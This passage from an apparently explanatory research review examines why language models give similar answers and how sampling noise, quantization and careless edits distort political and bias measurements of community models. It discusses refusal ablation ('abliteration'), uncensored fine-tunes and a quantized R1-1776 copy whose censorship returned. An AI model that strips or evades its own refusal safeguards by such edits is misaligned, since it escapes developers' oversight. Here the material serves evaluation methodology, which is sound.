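The original study compared these similarities with those between answers to unrelated requests, which score only about 0.1. This baseline is too low, because any two sensible answers to the same request will be more alike. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three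 times as often, so they were still more alike than these, but by much less than the first comparison suggested.

The reanalysis also found one dominant metaphor rather than two. In the original data, rivers appeared in 90% of the answers from 43 open-weight models, and weaving in only 3%. Rivers appeared in 81% of the answers from 15 newer models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The two sets of prompts differed slightly, but the open-weight models showed no sign of being more inventive. Neither study measured how often people choose a river, a very old metaphor for time.

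Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, avoided the problem of measuring similarity by asking for single words. The October 2026 version gave 105 models 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers to that prompt. Parikh scored each model by how unexpected its answers were, given the answers of all the others:

$$\text{surprisal} = \text{average of } -\log_2 P_{\text{others}}(\text{answer})$$

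Each additional bit means that a model's answers are half as common among the other models.

| Group | Models | Mean surprisal, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Persona- and community-tuned | 6 | 2.50 |
| Small open | 11 | 2.33 |
| Chinese labs | 27 | 1.59 |
| Enterprise | 7 | 1.56 |
| Leading US labs | 53 | 1.54 |

The first group, which includes Hermes, WizardLM-2 and MythoMax, gave the most unusual answers. This is some of the little evidence that community models are more varied than the assistants of large companies. But much of the difference disappeared when Parikh turned off random sampling where possible, so that a model gave its most likely answer. WizardLM-2 fell from 3.04 bits to 0.94, the lowest score of any model, because its earlier score reflected wider sampling and its most likely answers were very conventional. Models from Chinese labs, which publish many open-weight models, scored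 almost the same as those from American labs.

For 20 of the categories, Parikh also compared the models with American students from an earlier study. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers but only 36% of the students' first answers. For trees, "oak" made up 31% of the students' first answers. The students listed as many examples as they could, so the tasks weren't identical, but the gap is large.

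Models that choose the same words can still have opposite opinions. In Parikh's census, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.24 bits and the Grok models from version 4.5 onwards scored about 1.2, both very conventional results. Yet GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 mostly backed opposite parties in Convovo's midterm test. Models can also defend the same policy in different words. Text-similarity measures can miss disagreement too, because an essay for a higher minimum wage and one against it may share most of their vocabulary.

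### Does the sameness begin in pretraining?

Similar writing is still useful evidence about the stage of training at which models become alike. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that this happens in pretraining and that instruction tuning only reveals and strengthens the similarity. They fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which concerned the five topics they later tested. The model still favoured one metaphor for each of four topics, such as a river for time.

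One example for each topic was then added to the training data. When the example used the model's existing favourite, that favourite rose to between 48% and 92% of its answers. A single example comparing time to a sandwich or hope to ice cream didn't teach the model the comparison. Repeating the time metaphor five to seven times did, so fine-tuning can introduce a new answer, but the model learns a familiar one more easily.

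The preference also appeared without any fine-tuning. Given a plain opening to complete, the Llama base model produced varied metaphors for time. When Fortier and colleagues put "Sure! Happy to help." before the opening, as an assistant might, 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river. The OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 base models mostly compared time to a thief, so the most common metaphor isn't always the same across developers. All three models most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge.

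Parikh found similar evidence in four pretrained bases. Among the most popular answers in each category, the bases already ranked the other models' favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. One result fits this account less well. When asked to pick any word, the OLMo 3.1 32B base never gave "serendipity" in 199 valid answers, but after supervised fine-tuning it was the most common answer, at 14%.

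Ziaei's results and the pretraining explanation can both be true, because a base model can imitate many kinds of speaker. Ziaei asked the Llama base model to answer as many different people, and its answers varied more than people's do until supervised fine-tuning removed half of that variety. Fortier and colleagues found the strongest convergence when they made a base model sound like an assistant, which is the speaker that post-training makes the default.

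The pretraining explanation is better supported for word choice than for values, although Fortier and colleagues tested metaphors on only five topics and fine-tuned one base model. Bhatia and colleagues showed that the same base model could end up with different political positions after training on different data. Similar post-training may therefore explain more of the models' shared political lean than of their shared metaphors.

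On either explanation, refusal ablation shouldn't make models much more varied. It removes one direction from an assistant and leaves its pretraining and nearly all of its post-training in place. If the sameness begins in pretraining, even discarding all post-training wouldn't be enough to produce a new kind of assistant, because teaching the base model to act as an assistant again could bring back the same preferences. This happened with only 30 metaphors in the training data.

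An uncensored fine-tune is more likely to be different if its maker adds enough data with unusual opinions or styles. Removing refusals from ordinary assistant data adds neither. Partisan fine-tunes show that new data can change a model substantially, but without such data, the derivatives of a few popular families will tend to behave like their source models. In the census, related models shared rare answers more often than their general tendency to give unusual answers could explain.

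## Noise, damage and faulty files as sources of apparent diversity

Some community models in Parikh's census gave unusual answers only when random sampling was on. A model can likewise get an unusual score on a political questionnaire for reasons that have little to do with its opinions. Hub models are especially prone to such scores because many are small, a large share are compressed copies, and careless editing has damaged others.

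### Random answers and the political centre

*Navigating the digital spectrum*, from September 2026, gave the Political Compass Test to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Each model took the test in 300 combinations of language, wording, answer labels, answer order and other settings, at full (16-bit), 8-bit and 4-bit precision.

A model that answers at random has an expected score of zero on both axes. A model that always picks the first option also has an expected score of zero if the options are reordered, but if "strongly disagree" always comes first, it scores 4.36 points towards the authoritarian end of the social axis. The same fault can therefore look like centrism in one study and authoritarianism in another. Reordering doesn't correct for a model that always agrees, because agreement counts in the same direction on 31 of the 43 social statements.

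The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, scored close to the centre because its strong answers cancelled one another out. On both axes, exactly 50% of its answers pointed in the left-libertarian direction, the same share expected from a model that ignored the statements. The 27B version scored 71% and 70%. Gemma 3 1B also chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" for almost 80% of the statements. When the researchers told the 27B version to answer as a centrist, its share of strong answers fell from about 60% to about 25%.

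Random answers average out to the centre, but scores from single runs of the test have a standard deviation of about 2.0 points on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social one. A hundred models answering at random, once each, would therefore be more spread out on economics than the closed models in Sakhawat and colleagues' study (1.68) or the open-weight ones (0.85). Averaging ten runs per model, as Sakhawat and colleagues did, would reduce the random economic spread to about 0.6.

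Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) described the same problem earlier in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, on subjects such as health insurance and employment. All the models tended to choose the option labelled "A", especially those with a few billion parameters or fewer. When results were averaged over different option orders, the pretrained base models gave each answer about equally often.

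Such answers can make a model seem to represent a particular group. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the models appeared closest to whichever group had the most evenly divided answers. A survey of small hub models could therefore report that they represent an overlooked part of the public when their answers are mostly random.

### What compression changes

Compression can make a competent model less reliable too. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, compressed four models with 8 or 14 billion parameters in seven ways. On MMLU, the 8-bit copies scored within three points of the originals, while the 3-bit copies lost between 2.5 and 20.5 points. Copies with the same number of bits can also score differently. One 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.8, slightly above the original's 63.1, while another, which also rounded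 the activations, scored 47.5.

Whether compression seemed to reduce or increase bias depended on the test. The 3-bit Llama preferred stereotyped sentences to their opposites 66.7% of the time, down from 73.4% before compression and closer to the neutral 50%. But on questions about people that didn't give enough information for an answer, its bias score rose from 3.8 to 13.0.

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, looked at individual questions of this second type. They gave three models 12,148 questions for which the correct answer was always "unknown", and ran each question five times. They then took the questions that had drawn no stereotyped answers at full precision and counted how many drew at least one after compression:

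| Model | 8-bit | 6-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3.5 mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% |

Some of these changes would appear in any retest, because a question chosen for having no stereotyped answers can't improve. The 8-bit results suggest that this effect is below one percentage point. In the other direction, questions that had drawn stereotyped answers at full precision drew fewer of them at 3 bits (71%, down from 96%). Overall, the models answered "unknown" 63% of the time at 3 bits, compared with 76% before compression. A heavily compressed model might similarly stop saying that it takes no side on a political question, and so appear more opinionated than its source.

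The largest comparison, *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026), covers ten models, 50 compressed versions of them and 13 tests of social bias. Even where a model's overall score didn't change significantly, up to 21% of its answers switched between biased and unbiased. Answers that the original model was unsure of were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. The 4-bit versions changed 4 to 6 times as much as the 8-bit ones, and larger models did not consistently change less.

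Hua and colleagues found that compression was about as likely to reduce bias as to increase it. If political scores change in the same way, compressed copies will have about the same average score as their source models, but their scores will vary more.

The direct evidence on politics is more reassuring. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, numerical precision had the smallest effect of all the factors tested, whereas changing the language often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. But each result was an average over 300 combinations, and averaging would cancel out many changes in opposite directions. A survey that tests each model once would not cancel them out. The study also tested nothing below 4 bits, and some hub copies go down to 2.

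### Two copies of R1-1776

Compressing a model can bring back behavior that retraining had removed. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) tested two copies of the 70-billion-parameter version of R1-1776, Perplexity's retrained DeepSeek-R1. The 8-bit copy refused to discuss ten groups of politically sensitive topics, and the full-precision copy refused none. When asked about Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 8-bit copy skipped its reasoning and apologised, while the full-precision copy described the protests.

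Perplexity's own service had been running the compressed version of R1-1776, a problem the company had fixed by 8 April 2025. Before the fix, someone who tested the model through the service could have concluded that it was still censored, even though the full-precision file available for download was not.

The size of this difference is surprising, because an 8-bit copy usually behaves almost exactly like the original. The difference may arise because retraining changes many weights by less than a rounding step. For example, if the compressed file stores values in steps of 0.01, a weight that retraining moves from 0.500 to 0.503 is still stored as 0.50, and the change is lost. An uncensored or partisan fine-tune could partly return to its source model's stances in the same way. However, this is only one pair of files, and Naseh and colleagues found renewed refusals in just one of the compressed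 copies they tested.

A full-precision file can be faulty as well, like the abliterated Gemma with the outdated chat template that Fafuła had to replace.

### Damage in abliterated models

Different people's edits to the same model can damage it to different degrees. Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 12B Unified*, one hobbyist's report, compares twelve community versions of Google's Gemma 4 12B, all altered to reduce refusals. The tests included TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions; MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU; and 1,319 maths problems.

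| | Source model | Best variant | Median variant | Worst variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA score | 62.2% | 60.6% | 57.4% | 45.0% |
| MMLU-Pro score | 50.0% | 50.0% | 48.1% | 27.6% |
| Maths problems never finished | 7.6% | 6.9% | 8.5% | 38.2% |

Most of the variants kept nearly all of the source model's general knowledge, but a few lost a great deal. None of the tests was political. Still, on a political questionnaire, some of the differences between these twelve models' scores would probably come from how well each model was edited.

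Damage that keeps a model from finishing its answers can be mistaken for weak ability or a moderate political stance. In the maths tests, a model failed to finish a problem when it reasoned in circles until it reached the length limit. The worst variant solved only 53.1% of the problems, compared with 82.0% for the source model. Among the problems that each finished, though, the variant solved 86.0% and the source model 88.7%. In a political test that gives missing answers the midpoint score, a model with this fault would look moderate.

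All twelve variants scored lower on TruthfulQA. Arditi and colleagues had also found TruthfulQA to be an exception to their claim that refusal ablation barely affects other abilities, with scores falling by 1.4 points in a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and 3.5 in a 34-billion-parameter Yi model. A lower score may mean that a model has lost knowledge or that it has become more likely to repeat familiar claims. Some of the questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, so either kind of damage could be mistaken for a change in political outlook.

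### Changes that an average hides

A test score records which answer a model prefers on each question, but not how strongly. The truth margin measures the strength of the preference. It compares the probabilities that the model gives to a true and a false answer:

$$m = \frac{\ln P(\text{true})}{L_{\text{true}}} - \frac{\ln P(\text{false})}{L_{\text{false}}}$$

$L$ is the length of each answer in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Dividing by length prevents the formula from favouring the shorter answer. A positive margin means the true answer scores higher.

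The following invented example shows the margins of a source model and two altered copies on four questions:

| Question | Source model | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.05 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.25 |
| Score | 75% | 50% | 75% |

In copy A, every margin has moved 0.2 towards the false answer, but only question 3's margin was close enough to zero for the preferred answer to change. In copy B, every margin has halved. Its score is the same as the source model's, but further damage or a new wording could easily reverse some of its weakened preferences. A shift in one direction, as in copy A, suggests a new tendency, while a general move towards zero, as in copy B, suggests that the model has become less certain. The same analysis would work for political statements, with "agree" and "disagree" in place of the true and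 false answers.

As the leaderboard example showed, a near-tied answer can switch while the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a model and its source stays low. People who edit models often check only the average divergence over many prompts, so they can miss larger changes too. If 98 of 100 prompts have a divergence of 0.001 and the other two have a divergence of 1, the average is only about 0.02. The prompts may also not cover the affected subjects. Abliterlitics, for example, uses 100 harmless requests, which may include few or no contested political questions.

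### Subtracting the noise

If a group's measurement errors are unrelated to its models' real positions, the variance of the scores is the sum of the two variances:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{observed}} = \sigma^2_{\text{real}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$$

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, similarly divides the variation in a single model's results into differences between questions and differences between repeated answers to the same question.

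In another invented example, a group of closed models has a standard deviation of 8 points on a left–right scale, and a group of hub models has one of 12. The hub models seem to be 50% more spread out. The researcher then retests every model with reworded questions and finds a typical random error of 2 points for the closed models and 9 for the hub models. The real standard deviations are

$$\sqrt{8^2 - 2^2} = \sqrt{60} \approx 7.7 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt{12^2 - 9^2} = \sqrt{63} \approx 7.9$$

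The difference between the groups has shrunk from 4 points to about 0.2.

To estimate the noise, the researcher can test each model twice, take the standard deviation of the differences between the two scores, and divide it by $\sqrt{2}$. A small error in this estimate changes the result considerably. If the hub models' noise were 8 points, their real standard deviation would be 8.9, and if it were 10, it would be 6.6. Reducing the noise directly is safer. Averaging nine reworded tests per model would cut the hub models' noise from 9 points to 3 and bring their observed standard deviation down to about 8.5.

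Retesting reveals only errors that vary between runs. A garbled chat template or a consistent tendency to agree distorts the score the same way in every run, so subtracting the variation between runs won't remove the distortion. Some of the spread in scores among small open-weight models in Zhang, Chen and colleagues' survey may come from such errors.

### Checks for a sound comparison

A comparison of hub models with their sources or with closed assistants needs at least these five checks:

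1. Identical prompts. The researcher should compare the final text that reaches each open-weight model, including whatever the chat template adds. Every model should also get the same mix of wordings, option orders and reversed statements.

2. Repeated runs. These need to vary the wording, because turning off random sampling can make a model look steadier than it is. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, less random sampling made the larger models' scores more sensitive to the prompt, and the total variation stayed about the same.

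3. Full-precision files. These show what an edit or fine-tune did before compression added its own effects. Popular compressed copies need a separate test, since Rager and colleagues recommend auditing a model in the form that people actually use.

4. Competence controls. Factual questions and a count of unfinished or unreadable answers will identify badly damaged models. Role-play is another useful check. Gemma 3 12B moved from −2.73 on the economic axis to 6.94 when told to support free markets and to −7.42 when told to be a Marxist, but the 1B version stayed near the centre in every role. If a model can't follow such instructions, a central score is no evidence that it is moderate.

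5. Matched pairs. Comparing a derivative with its own source, question by question, removes much of the noise that comes from the choice of questions. In Wang's example of a test with 164 programming problems, the smallest difference that researchers can reliably detect between two models is about 11 points if they compare only overall scores from single runs. It falls to between 2 and 4 points if they match the questions and average repeated runs. Adding a copy of the source model with a random edit of the same size, as Reblitz-Richardson did for moral verdicts, would show how far damage alone can move a score.
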